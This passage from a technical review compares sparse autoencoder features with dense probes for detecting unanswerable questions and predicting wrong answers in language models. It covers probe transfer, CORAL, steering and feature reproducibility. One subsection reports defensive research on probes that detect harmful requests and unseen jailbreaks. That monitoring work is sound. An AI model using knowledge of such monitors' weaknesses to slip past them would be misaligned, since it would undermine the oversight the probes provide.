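Heindrich and colleagues suggest two causes, unsuitable training objectives and feature splitting, but test neither. Feature splitting means an autoencoder has several narrow features where a person would expect one general one. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) gives the example of "is letter L", which a model might represent as "capital L or lowercase L". Its artificial tests imitate such concepts by combining two or three known features.

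The sparsity penalty encourages splitting. If a dictionary has one feature for "there is a passage" and another for "the answer is missing", a passage without the answer activates both, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature for "the passage lacks the answer" reduces the penalty to $\lambda$. An autoencoder with 131,000 features has room for many such special cases. Gemma Scope also has autoencoders with 16,384 features for the same layers, so the effect of splitting can be tested. If splitting is the problem, features chosen on SQuAD from the narrower dictionary should transfer better, and the best features for the different datasets should overlap more.

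Another possibility is that the SQuAD features depend on the format of the task. Heindrich and colleagues reworded the SQuAD prompt in five ways, for example by replacing "passage" and "question" with "excerpt" and "inquiry", and the changes made little difference to the features or the dense probe. But every version had a text followed by a question about it. A stronger test would put the equations in that form: "The value of n is 17 and the value of u is 38. What is n times t?" If SQuAD features worked on this version but not on the original, the format would explain the failure on the original.

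Research on truth probes suggests that the prompt can strongly affect how well they transfer between tasks. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), when the prompt contained no instruction, probes trained on one arithmetic task had an average AUROC of 0.96 on factual tasks, while probes trained on another transferred only weakly. When the prompt asked the model to assess truth, the averages rose to 1.0 for the first set of probes and 0.96 for the second. Perhaps an instruction to say whether each question is answerable would likewise make the model represent the five datasets more similarly.

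If weak selection data is the cause, better data should fix the problem without any change to the autoencoder or the prompts. A researcher could correct the labels in BoolQ, replace the swapped passages with questions written to be unanswerable, and search again. They could also run the search separately on each half of SQuAD. If the top features differed, the ranking would be too noisy to trust, and more questions might be enough to improve it.

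### Familiar concepts in new combinations

A classifier can also fail on new data because a concept it has learned occurs there alongside different concepts. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, studied this with artificial data, where the true concepts are known. Each activation vector is

$$y = Az,$$

where $z$ lists the strengths of all the concepts, nearly all of them zero, and the columns of $A$ are the concepts' directions. There are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. The task is to tell whether the first concept's strength $z_1$ is above 0.5. When the first concept is active in the training data, its companions come from one half of the other concepts. In the test data, they come from the other half.

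An invented example with three concepts in two dimensions shows why a linear probe fails. Let the directions be 120 degrees apart:

$$a_1 = (1, 0),\quad a_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad a_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The training data contain concepts 1 and 2 together, and concepts 2 and 3 together. Consider the linear score

$$s = y_1 + \frac{y_2}{\sqrt3} = z_1 - z_3.$$

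When concepts 1 and 2 are active, $z_3$ is zero and $s$ equals $z_1$. When concepts 2 and 3 are active, $s$ is never positive, so the rule "$s > 0.5$" is right on all the training data. But if concepts 1 and 3 are active together with strengths of 0.9 and 0.6, $s$ is 0.3 and the rule gives the wrong answer. With strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, its accuracy on this new pair is only 62.5 per cent.

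The activations still contain enough information to recover $z_1$ exactly. At these angles, only one pair of concepts can produce any given point, so a method can first identify the active concepts and then compute $z_1$. A single JumpReLU feature cannot do this because it only applies a threshold to a linear score, and the one-feature classifiers of Heindrich and colleagues have the same limitation.

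Combining several SAE features could in principle do better, but in the experiments it gave no consistent advantage over a linear probe on the raw activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared SAE features with an algorithm that solves for the active concepts separately for each input, instead of using a trained encoder. Given the true directions, the algorithm was about 97 per cent accurate on new combinations, so the task is solvable. When it had to learn the directions itself, it scored 92 per cent with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83 per cent for the linear probe, but it did worse than the probe when there were many more concepts.

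The autoencoders' main fault was their decoder directions. Neither running the per-input algorithm on an autoencoder's own directions nor adding training data helped much. The exception was a TopK autoencoder on a small problem with 100 concepts. Its directions were nearly right, and the per-input algorithm recovered the concepts well from them.

This may explain the answerability results. In SQuAD, a missing answer always occurs with a passage and a question about it, so a feature that partly tracks the passage and question can score well there and fail on equations. But the artificial data were built so that the first concept is the same in training and test, whereas Gemma may not represent a missing fact and an undefined variable as one concept. Barin-Pacela and colleagues did test real activations, including those of Gemma 2 2B, but their training and test texts were of the same kind.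 They note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language. One could build a small one for answerability by training on history passages with missing dates and sports passages with missing names, then testing on history passages with missing names.

### Selecting on several datasets at once

One remedy is to accept only features that work on several datasets, as Ferrando and colleagues did with their four entity types. To test whether the selected features also work on new data, a researcher would select features using four of the five datasets, measure their accuracy on the fifth, and repeat this with each dataset left out in turn.

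Pooling all the questions into one selection set is simpler but riskier. If 80 per cent of the questions in one dataset are answerable and 20 per cent in another of the same size, a feature that only distinguishes the two datasets is 80 per cent accurate on the pool. Scoring each dataset separately avoids this problem.

If answerability is split among narrow features, no single feature will pass on every dataset. The researcher could then combine the best features from each dataset, which would cover the known kinds of unanswerable question but might not work on a new kind.

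The closest evidence on using many datasets comes from dense probes, and it is mixed. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to separate true from false answers, mainly in Llama 2 7B. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, was 82 per cent accurate on that dataset and 54 per cent on eight others. Training on about 40 datasets raised accuracy on unseen tasks to about 70 per cent. The variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples, and an average of 10 examples per dataset was enough for good results.

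Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, were less successful with seven datasets of factual, biological and mathematical questions. When they trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, performance dropped substantially for every held-out dataset. But a single probe trained on all seven did almost as well as a separate probe for each. A single direction could therefore work for all the tasks it was trained on without working for a new one. They also trained sparse probes, which use only a few dimensions of the activation vector, and most pairs of tasks shared less than 15 per cent of those dimensions. Some of this low overlap may be arbitrary, because training a sparse probe selects more or less at random among dimensions that carry the same information.

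Differences between the two studies could explain their disagreement. Liu and colleagues trained on far more datasets, and their false answers were mostly wrong options or answers made up by another model. Azizian and colleagues used each model's own answers, which is closer to predicting correctness and probably harder. Even the more optimistic result is only 70 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Selecting among fixed SAE features is also more restrictive than fitting a dense probe.

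Lavi and colleagues tried a different remedy, choosing a direction by its effect on the model rather than by its accuracy. For each layer and token position, they subtracted the average activation on answerable questions from the average on unanswerable ones. They then kept the direction that, when added to the activations, most increased the probability of the reply "unanswerable". On unseen datasets, the share of unanswerable questions that the direction detected fell by 7.4 per cent, compared with 30.2 per cent for a trained classifier. The advantage was smaller in macro F1, which also counts false alarms, and the classifier transferred better to one of the four datasets. Lavi and colleagues also computed the direction and the classifier differently, so the selection rule may not explain the whole advantage. The same rule would be easy to try on SAE features by shortlisting the most accurate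 ones on SQuAD, steering with each, and keeping the one that most often makes the model decline to answer.

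## Selected features compared with dense probes

The main alternative to selecting a few features is a dense probe on the whole activation vector. For predicting answerability, neither method was consistently better on new datasets. For predicting correctness, the strongest case for dense probes is CORAL, which Miao and colleagues published in February 2026. They argue that information about correctness is spread over too many dimensions for a few selected features to capture.

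### Predicting the error in the model's confidence

CORAL works on multiple-choice questions. Its probe predicts the residual, the gap between the ideal probability of option $j$ and the model's own, $p_j$:

$$r_j = \begin{cases} 1 - p_j & \text{if option } j \text{ is right} \\ -p_j & \text{if option } j \text{ is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

This target tests what the activations add to the confidence the model already expresses. Suppose options with a probability of 0.3 are right 30 per cent of the time. Their average residual is $0.3 \times 0.7 - 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0$, so the probability alone does not help predict the residual of any particular option. A probe that predicts it must use something else in the activations. A probe trained on plain correctness can succeed more easily, by reproducing the model's confidence.

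However, few chat models are that well calibrated. If options with a probability of 0.9 are right only 70 per cent of the time, their average residual is −0.2, and the probe can learn to correct this overconfidence from the confidence alone. Temperature scaling, which divides the model's log-probabilities by a constant, can also correct much of it without changing which option ranks first. A gain in accuracy is therefore better evidence than a gain in calibration that the activations contain information beyond the model's confidence.

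The probe is a neural network with four hidden layers, and its training penalises large outputs as well as errors. The depth seems unnecessary, since linear probes did slightly better than networks with one to three hidden layers and deeper ones brought no further gain. The program subtracts the average prediction over the $n$ options from each prediction $\hat r_j$ to get $\tilde r_j$, and then adjusts the probabilities:

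$$p'_j = \frac{\max(p_j + \gamma\,\tilde r_j,\, 0)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(p_i + \gamma\,\tilde r_i,\, 0)}.$$

A strength of $\gamma = 1$ worked best. Suppose the model gives four options probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the probe predicts −0.15, 0.29, 0.03 and 0.03. The average prediction is 0.05, so the centred values are −0.20, 0.24, −0.02 and −0.02. Adding these to the model's probabilities gives 0.30, 0.54, 0.13 and 0.03, so the answer changes from the first option to the second.

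### Relative gains and percentage points

Miao and colleagues tested chat or instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek, each with about 7 billion parameters. For each model, they trained one probe on MMLU and another on 10,000 questions from CommonsenseQA and RACE, a reading-comprehension dataset. They then applied the second probe, without retraining, to the last four benchmarks in this table. Each cell gives the accuracy before and after the adjustment.

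| Benchmark | Mistral | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 61.3 → 64.2 | 73.2 → 74.2 | 50.8 → 54.0 | 2.4 |
| RACE | 61.4 → 74.9 | 58.4 → 71.0 | 55.7 → 73.1 | 14.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 73.7 → 74.4 | 84.7 → 85.0 | 70.5 → 72.2 | 0.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 61.9 → 73.5 | 64.3 → 74.4 | 54.2 → 63.8 | 10.5 |
| HellaSwag | 81.2 → 82.4 | 77.6 → 81.4 | 76.4 → 82.0 | 3.5 |
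| OpenBookQA | 50.4 → 63.2 | 49.8 → 65.4 | 48.0 → 62.8 | 14.4 |
| Math-MC | 44.9 → 45.7 | 56.8 → 58.0 | 40.0 → 43.7 | 1.9 |

The paper's headline improvements of 10 per cent, and 14 per cent on the transfer benchmarks, are relative gains, equal to 5.9 and 7.6 percentage points. RACE accounts for about four fifths of the gain on the first three benchmarks, and the average gain on the other two is only 1.6 points. The conference slides by Miao and colleagues show a much larger gain on one transfer benchmark, Math-MC, where Mistral rises from 27.4 to 45.7 per cent. In the paper, the unadjusted model already scores 44.9 per cent, and a competing steering method scores close to 27.4.

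Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. The researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighted by the number of answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(S_b) - \text{conf}(S_b)\big|.$$

If 60 of 100 answers have a confidence of 0.9 and 45 of them are right, while the other 40 have a confidence of 0.6 and 24 are right, the ECE is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.09$, or 9 points. CORAL reduced ECE from 13.1 to 5.6 points on average over the first three benchmarks.

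The accuracy gains may vary so much because of how the baseline scores options. Miao and colleagues used templates from EleutherAI's evaluation software. In the usual versions, the prompts for MMLU and CommonsenseQA list lettered options, and the model picks a letter. The prompts for RACE, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA never show the options together. Instead, the software compares the probabilities the model assigns to each option's text after the question. These probabilities also depend on an option's length and wording, so they can badly understate the model's ability. The probe may largely be correcting for this. HellaSwag fits this explanation less well, because it is also scored by text but its gains are modest. Testing the unadjusted models on RACE with lettered options would show how much of the 14.5-point gain remains.

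Even so, the probe improved all twelve transfer scores, while dense probes for answerability were unstable on new datasets. Centring probably helps, because a new dataset may shift the probe's output by the same amount for every option, and subtracting the average removes that shift. But the method needs a list of candidate answers, and all seven benchmarks are multiple-choice.

### Removing and amplifying sparse features

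To test whether a few features could do the same job, Miao and colleagues trained their own sparse autoencoders, with 16,384 to 65,536 features. They chose 300 features by activation frequency and correlation with the residual, and removed them one at a time. The average change in ECE was 0.0125 percentage points. For accuracy, the middle half of the changes lay within 0.0119 points of zero, equivalent to one question in the 8,400-question MMLU training set.

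They contrast this result with CORAL's calibration gain of about 15 points on MMLU, but the two figures come from different operations. CORAL reads 4,096 dimensions at once and changes the output probabilities directly, whereas the ablation removes one of thousands of features, and the rest of the model can compensate. If 200 features each add 0.01 to the score of the right option, removing any one of them will almost never change the answer, but removing all 200 lowers that score by 2. Near-copies also hide effects, because when one is removed, the other still has nearly the same influence on the answer. The result therefore rules out a single dominant feature among the 300, but a group of them could still be useful.

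Miao and colleagues also steered with groups of 50 to 300 features. Steering with the top 128 lowered accuracy by 0.12 points and raised ECE by 0.14, changes too small to distinguish from no effect. The steering may have been too weak, because the weights add up to one across all the selected features. If 128 features had equal weights, each weight would be 1/128, and steering at a strength of 1 would raise each active feature by less than 1 per cent, whereas CorrSteer adds a feature's whole typical activation.

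Miao and colleagues also ran CorrSteer on DeepSeek 7B Chat. With steering, the model scored 51.0 per cent on the MMLU test questions, against a baseline of 50.84, and its ECE was 22.01 points, against 22.12. The evaluation software compares only the probabilities of the listed options, so steering could not raise the score by making more replies valid. More valid replies may account for most of CorrSteer's gain on MMLU with Gemma, and if so, no gain would be expected here. However, the result comes from a single model with newly trained autoencoders, and Miao and colleagues do not report which version of CorrSteer they used or how strongly it steered.

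CorrSteer is also limited by adding the same vector for every question, whereas CORAL computes a separate correction for each option of each question. This limitation is unrelated to sparsity, and dense directions can fail under it too. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a dense probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.716 on one held-out split and 0.610 on a separate test, but adding fixed linear directions to the residual stream did not correct the answers.

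### A fair test of features against a dense probe

A fair test would compare features with dense activations separately for reading and for steering. For reading, the researcher would keep the model, questions, layer, pooling and target the same, and train linear probes on one feature, on 16, on 128 and on the whole activation vector. The researcher would then put each probe's predictions into CORAL's formula. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction would help to locate any loss in performance. If it did as well as the dense probe while the 128-feature probe did worse, the loss would come from the feature selection rather than the autoencoder.

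To compare steering, the researcher would add either the combined direction of the selected features or the dense direction, at the same layers and tokens and with the same total length, and measure both with the same answer format. The researcher should choose the strength for each using validation data. CORAL's comparison with CorrSteer changes the representation, the intervention and the amount of information about each question at the same time, so researchers can't tell from CORAL's lead which of these matters.

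*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) comes close to the reading test, though with GPT-2 Small and a very simple task. The model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Logistic regressions predicted its failures with these AUROCs:

| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best feature | 0.839 |
| Top 10 features | 0.837 |
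| Top 20 features | 0.872 |
| Top 50 features | 0.920 |
| Top 100 features | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 features | 0.933 |
| Residual stream, 768 dimensions | 0.929 |

One feature alone predicts correctness fairly well, and adding the next nine does not improve the prediction, perhaps because they overlap with the first. About 50 to 100 features are enough to match the dense probe, but even the whole dictionary does not clearly beat it.

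### Few dimensions, many features

Miao and colleagues give two more reasons to think the signal is distributed. They trained a separate probe on each of DeepSeek's 960 attention heads and measured $R^2$, the share of the variation in the residual that the probe explains. The highest $R^2$ for any head was 0.085, and it took 526 heads to reach 80 per cent of the sum of all the values. But this sum counts shared information once for every head that has it. If all 960 heads carried the same signal, it would take 768 of them to reach 80 per cent, even though each one would contain the whole signal.

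They also reduced the residual stream to its principal components, the directions in which activations vary most, and found that $R^2$ was still growing slowly at 100 components. These components are ordered by variance rather than by relevance to correctness. $R^2$ would also grow slowly if a single relevant direction with little variance were spread across hundreds of components.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, instead picked directions by their covariance with the correctness label. In 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, detection worked best with two to eight dimensions and got worse with more. The paper shares several authors with CorrSteer, but its results favour dense probes. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 on supplied answers from TruthfulQA, while individual SAE features explained less than 6 per cent of the variance. If that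 means variance in the labels, and the scores are roughly normal, 6 per cent would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.64. The probe's AUROC of 0.93 on Gemma 2 2B would correspond to about 52 per cent.

A signal can occupy few dimensions and still be spread over many features. For example, a direction made of equal parts of 400 perpendicular features has a cosine of only 0.05 with each of them. A dense probe can learn that direction as a whole, but a feature search has to find 400 weak correlations. This would reconcile the two papers, although their targets also differ, since CORAL predicts only the part of correctness that the model's confidence doesn't explain. In *The Confidence Manifold*, moving activations along the probe's direction changed the hallucination rate of Qwen2 7B by 9.1 points, a more encouraging result for dense steering than that of *Decodable but Not Corrected*.

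### Sparse probes on 113 datasets

The broadest comparison, by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, doesn't focus on correctness. It covers 113 two-class tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether a supplied answer to a science question is right. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core tests on Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose mean activation differed most between the two classes, and compared it with five kinds of classifier trained on the full activations.

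The test simulates a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one with the best validation score. If sparse probes are useful, adding them to the options should raise the score on test data. The practitioner would have picked a sparse probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test score fell slightly. Adding sparse probes also brought no average improvement with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. Validation scores are unreliable when labels are deliberately corrupted, so sparse probes were compared directly with logistic regression in that setting, and they again showed no advantage.

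A weak baseline can make sparse probes look better than they are. When Kantamneni and colleagues used each feature's maximum over the prompt instead of its value at the last token, the share of tasks on which sparse probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. The share fell to 8.7 per cent when they gave the dense probes a learned way to pool tokens. They raise the same objection to the single-token baseline used by Gallifant and colleagues.

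Sparse probes also often did worse than logistic regression when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations because the feature was not active on the French phrase. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate that it would miss the phrase in French.

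### Harmful prompts and new jailbreaks

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that a dense probe generalized better than sparse probes when detecting harmful requests to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They trained the probes on some jailbreaks and datasets and tested them on others. The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the new data. Single features could not fit even the training set well. A probe using about 20 features was nearly perfect on familiar data but clearly worse on the new data. The team had expected sparse probes to do better on unfamiliar data, because a probe limited to a few clean concepts should have less room to fit accidental patterns.

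Part of the performance loss occurs before any features are selected, and it appears mostly on new prompts. A dense probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction scored 0.0018 lower than an ordinary dense probe on familiar test prompts and 0.048 lower on new ones. Fine-tuning the autoencoders on chat data reduced the gap on new prompts to 0.039.

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the autoencoder may have failed to learn the right ones. It may also represent accidental patterns as well as real ones, in which case making a probe sparse would not favor the real ones. All of these explanations could apply to correctness. Harmful intent is easier to detect, though, because it is usually visible in the prompt, and the dense probe's score was nearly perfect, so features could hardly improve on it. After these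 and similar results, the team gave fundamental work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool.

Experiments on artificial data support the second explanation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on data whose true features they knew. In the conference version, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features while explaining about 71 per cent of the variance. Features may be easier or harder to recover from real activations, but a good reconstruction evidently does not guarantee that the dictionary contains the feature someone is looking for.

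### The model's own confidence as a baseline

The model's own output probabilities are a simpler baseline than a dense probe. They usually predict correctness to some extent and take almost no extra computation. A researcher can use the probability of the chosen letter for multiple-choice questions, or the average log-probability of the tokens for longer answers. The entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens, is available even before the answer starts.

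A feature with an AUROC of 0.70 is not much use if the answer's probability alone has an AUROC of 0.75 and adding the feature doesn't raise it. This could well happen with one-letter answers, because the probability and the features often come from the same token position. RAGLens beat uncertainty-based methods at detecting unsupported statements, which is a different task from detecting wrong answers.

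The evidence that activations can predict correctness comes mostly from dense probes. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho and colleagues compared these probes with P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether an answer is true, and with semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. The probes did far better on TruthfulQA but only tied on standard question answering. TruthfulQA targets misconceptions, so the model's confidence should be misleading there. On ordinary questions, the activations may add little to what the output already shows. However, the probe in *Decodable but Not Corrected* beat all five uncertainty measures that need only one run of the model.

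Testing the two kinds of predictor together is more informative than comparing their separate scores. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) fits a single regression with five predictors: two correctness probes, the answer's average log-probability, the entropy before the answer and a measure based on the model's internal circuits. It then divides the explained variance among the five, averaging over the orders in which they could enter. The same analysis with selected features would show how much they add to confidence as a predictor. A researcher could also rank features by their correlation with CORAL's target, $r_j$, instead of with plain correctness, which would give less credit to features that only repeat the model's confidence.

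Comparisons also need to control for problem difficulty, since both features and confidence can reflect it. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a study of models that generate text by gradually refining it, collects several attempts at each problem. Its AUROC measures how often a successful attempt scores higher than a failed attempt at the same problem, so a predictor based only on problem difficulty gets 0.5. The study uses this measure to compare the probe with token entropy and log-probability.

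### Uses for a short list

Features are still easier to inspect than a dense direction, although their descriptions are often unreliable. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of predicting clinical-trial outcomes, one language model named each selected feature, and a second used only that name to try to identify the passages where the feature was active. The names passed this test for 46 per cent of SAE features, 25 per cent of neurons and 20 per cent of random directions. On a harder version, the shares were 25, 7 and 4 per cent. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989 but was automatically described as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

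Inspecting selected features is most useful when it exposes a bad predictor. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* reports that 30 to 78 per cent of the top-ranked "reasoning" features, depending on the model, layer and dataset, had more than half of their total activation on 30 different tokens. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions from eight datasets, found that 26 of its 55 final candidates were still tagged as artifacts or as tied to a particular meaning. A dense probe could rely on the same patterns, but this would be harder to notice.

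There is little evidence that selected features need fewer labels than dense probes. With 25 labelled answers, the highest correlation with correctness arising by chance among 16,384 features would be roughly 0.88, so a search over the whole dictionary could hardly distinguish predictive features from chance ones. By contrast, *The Confidence Manifold* describes a dense classifier that uses only an activation's distances to the average correct and average incorrect activations. With 25 labels, it reached an AUROC of 0.69 on GPT-2, about 90 per cent of its score with all the data. A researcher who already has a few candidate features from another dataset would need far fewer labels to test them than to search the whole dictionary, if those features transfer.

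The best argument for features is that they can reveal something nobody thought to look for. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026), Peng, Movva and colleagues respond to the negative results by accepting that autoencoders may be worse for acting on known concepts, such as detecting a labeled property, but arguing that they are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. Predicting correctness is mostly a matter of acting on a known concept, while finding out why a model fails is closer to discovering an unknown one.

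DeepMind's team found that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. It separated them well because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team corrected the formatting before training the final probes, so the features helped the dense probe reach its excellent score. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a set of human and machine-written texts, where the machine's texts more often ended with a full stop. They could also find it without autoencoders, by running an ordinary dense probe over a large body of text and looking at the tokens where it was most active. But public collections and feature browsers make autoencoders a quick way to find such flaws. A researcher could read the top correctness features to find faults in the data, fix them, and then train a dense probe to make the predictions.

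## Testing selected features for chance discovery, reproducibility and effect

The top correctness features are worth interpreting only if they didn't arise by chance. A feature can rank highly because of a chance correlation in a few hundred answers, or because one training run of the autoencoder happened to produce it. Anyone who wants to steer with a feature also needs evidence that changing it changes the model's answers, which a correlation can't provide. Researchers have developed tests for all three problems, but almost entirely on tasks other than predicting correctness.

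### A decoy for every feature

Among thousands of useless features, the best will correlate noticeably with any set of labels by chance. Model-X knockoffs, a statistical method from 2018, limit the share of useless features in the final selection. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied the method to SAE features.

The first step is to generate an artificial copy, or knockoff, of every feature. The knockoffs must correlate with one another, and with the other original features, just as the originals do. Swapping a feature with its knockoff would then leave the joint distribution of activations unchanged. The program generates knockoffs without using the labels, so they contain no information about the label beyond what the originals provide. A knockoff can still correlate with the label because it resembles features that do. If a useless feature correlates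 with the label only through a useful neighbour, its knockoff should correlate with the label just as strongly.

Next, the researcher trains one classifier on the originals and knockoffs together. With $\beta_j$ for the weight on feature $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ for the weight on its knockoff, the feature's score is

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|.$$

A useless feature is as likely to get a smaller weight than its knockoff as a larger one, so its score is equally likely to be negative or positive. The number of scores at or below $-t$ therefore indicates how many useless features score $t$ or more. The threshold is the smallest $t$ for which

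$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q.$$

If we keep only the features that reach this threshold, the expected share of false selections among them is at most $q$. This expectation is an average over repeated experiments, so the share in a single list can exceed $q$.

Enkhbayar used Pythia-70M, a language model with only 70 million parameters, and 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The autoencoder had 32,768 features, but estimating their correlations requires more sentences than features, so Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation. With $q = 0.1$, the method selected 129 of them. By the formula, at most 11 features can have scored at or below the negative of the threshold, since $12/129$ is 0.093 and $13/129$ is just over 0.1.

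The method limits how many irrelevant features it selects but not how many relevant ones it misses, so it does not establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that the remaining 75 per cent carry no relevant signal. It also tests only whether each feature adds anything to the other 511, so it can reject a feature that predicts sentiment well but has a near-copy among them.

The main weakness is that Enkhbayar drew the knockoffs from a normal distribution, whereas SAE features are never negative and often exactly zero. One of the ten highest-scoring features was active on about 5 per cent of sentences, but a normally distributed copy of it would almost never be zero. Swapping the feature with its copy would clearly change the distribution of the data, so the guarantee is only approximate. The study also used only one random draw of knockoffs, and its reported accuracy of 77.4 per cent was measured on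 the training sentences.

No published study appears to have tried knockoffs on correctness labels. With $q = 0.1$, the method selects either at least ten features or none, because the fraction that must not exceed $q$ is 1 divided by the number selected even when there are no negative scores. If only three features predict correctness, it will usually select none. Raising $q$ to 0.25 lowers the minimum to four. Small benchmarks also limit the number of candidate features. The 108 HarmBench answers that Cho and colleagues used for selection would allow fewer than 108.

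Keeping only the most active features could also remove a rare but reliable error signal before the test begins. Ferrando and colleagues did nearly the opposite, discarding features active on more than 2 per cent of ordinary tokens.

### Training the autoencoder again

A feature's correlation with correctness can be real even if the feature appears in only one autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. When the autoencoders had 131,000 features and were trained on a feedforward network in Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features appeared in both runs. TopK autoencoders depended more on the seed than ReLU autoencoders, an older design that keeps every activation above zero.

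Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data instead. They compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 or 50 million token activations with one trained on 500 million, pairing the features one to one by the similarity of their directions. They did this separately for encoder and decoder directions. A feature counts as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. These are the results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active features:

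| Autoencoder | Training activations | Same partner in both pairings | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

The lowest figures may partly reflect unfinished training. Ghosh and colleagues state that they kept the number of training steps fixed and used each activation once. These statements can't both be true with a batch size of 2,048, because 5 million activations fill only about 2,400 batches, while the full data fills 244,000.

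The agreement on partners, however, may be too high. In two of the three example pairs, the features have the same index number in both autoencoders, which would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same weights. One of these pairs has a similarity below 0.2, and one of its features is described as responding to the word "average" and the other to mathematical formatting. The features in such a pair probably have little in common beyond their initial weights.

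Once trained on 25 to 50 million activations, the autoencoders reconstructed activations almost as well as the version trained on the full dataset. The best single feature for recognizing a given concept was about as accurate at every data size. If the same holds for correctness, a retrained autoencoder would probably contain some feature that predicts errors equally well, but that feature could have a different direction and description. The claim that a single feature in a layer can predict errors would then be reproducible, but an explanation of the errors based on that feature's description might not be.

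CorrSteer's set for Gemma 2 2B has 25 features, one for each layer it uses. At the 30 per cent rate that Paulo and Belrose found, only seven or eight would reappear after retraining with another seed. The true number could be higher, because features with a strong effect may be more stable than average. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that unstable features have little individual effect on the model. They also found that groups of these features cover roughly the same small part of the activation space in each run, although each run divides it into features differently. For unstable features, it may make more sense to test whether a group predicts correctness than to interpret its members one by one.

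Public collections rarely include a second training run with the same settings, so estimating feature stability from one run would be useful. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 study of seed dependence, six statistics from a single run predicted feature stability with an AUROC of 0.869 when 64 features were active per token. With 256 active features, stability stayed near zero at every amount of training data tested, which is a reason to look for correctness features in sparser autoencoders.

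Finding a feature again in a second autoencoder does not rule out a chance correlation with correctness. Both autoencoders encode the same activations of the same model, so if a feature correlates with correctness by luck on 108 answers, its counterpart will too. The researcher has to test both features on new answers.

### Input features and output features

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured separately what activates a feature and how the feature affects the output. Both scores use the 20 highest-ranked tokens from projecting the feature's decoder direction directly onto the model's vocabulary. For the input score, they take 20 to 100 sentences that activate the feature and find the token in each where it is most active. The score is the share of these tokens that are among the top 20.

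For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience,". Let $r$ be the rank of the best-placed of the 20 tokens among all $|V|$ tokens in the vocabulary, and $p$ its probability. Then

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{out} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{normal}}.$$

The factor in brackets is close to 1 for any token near the top, so the score is roughly how much the feature increases the probability of one of its favoured tokens.

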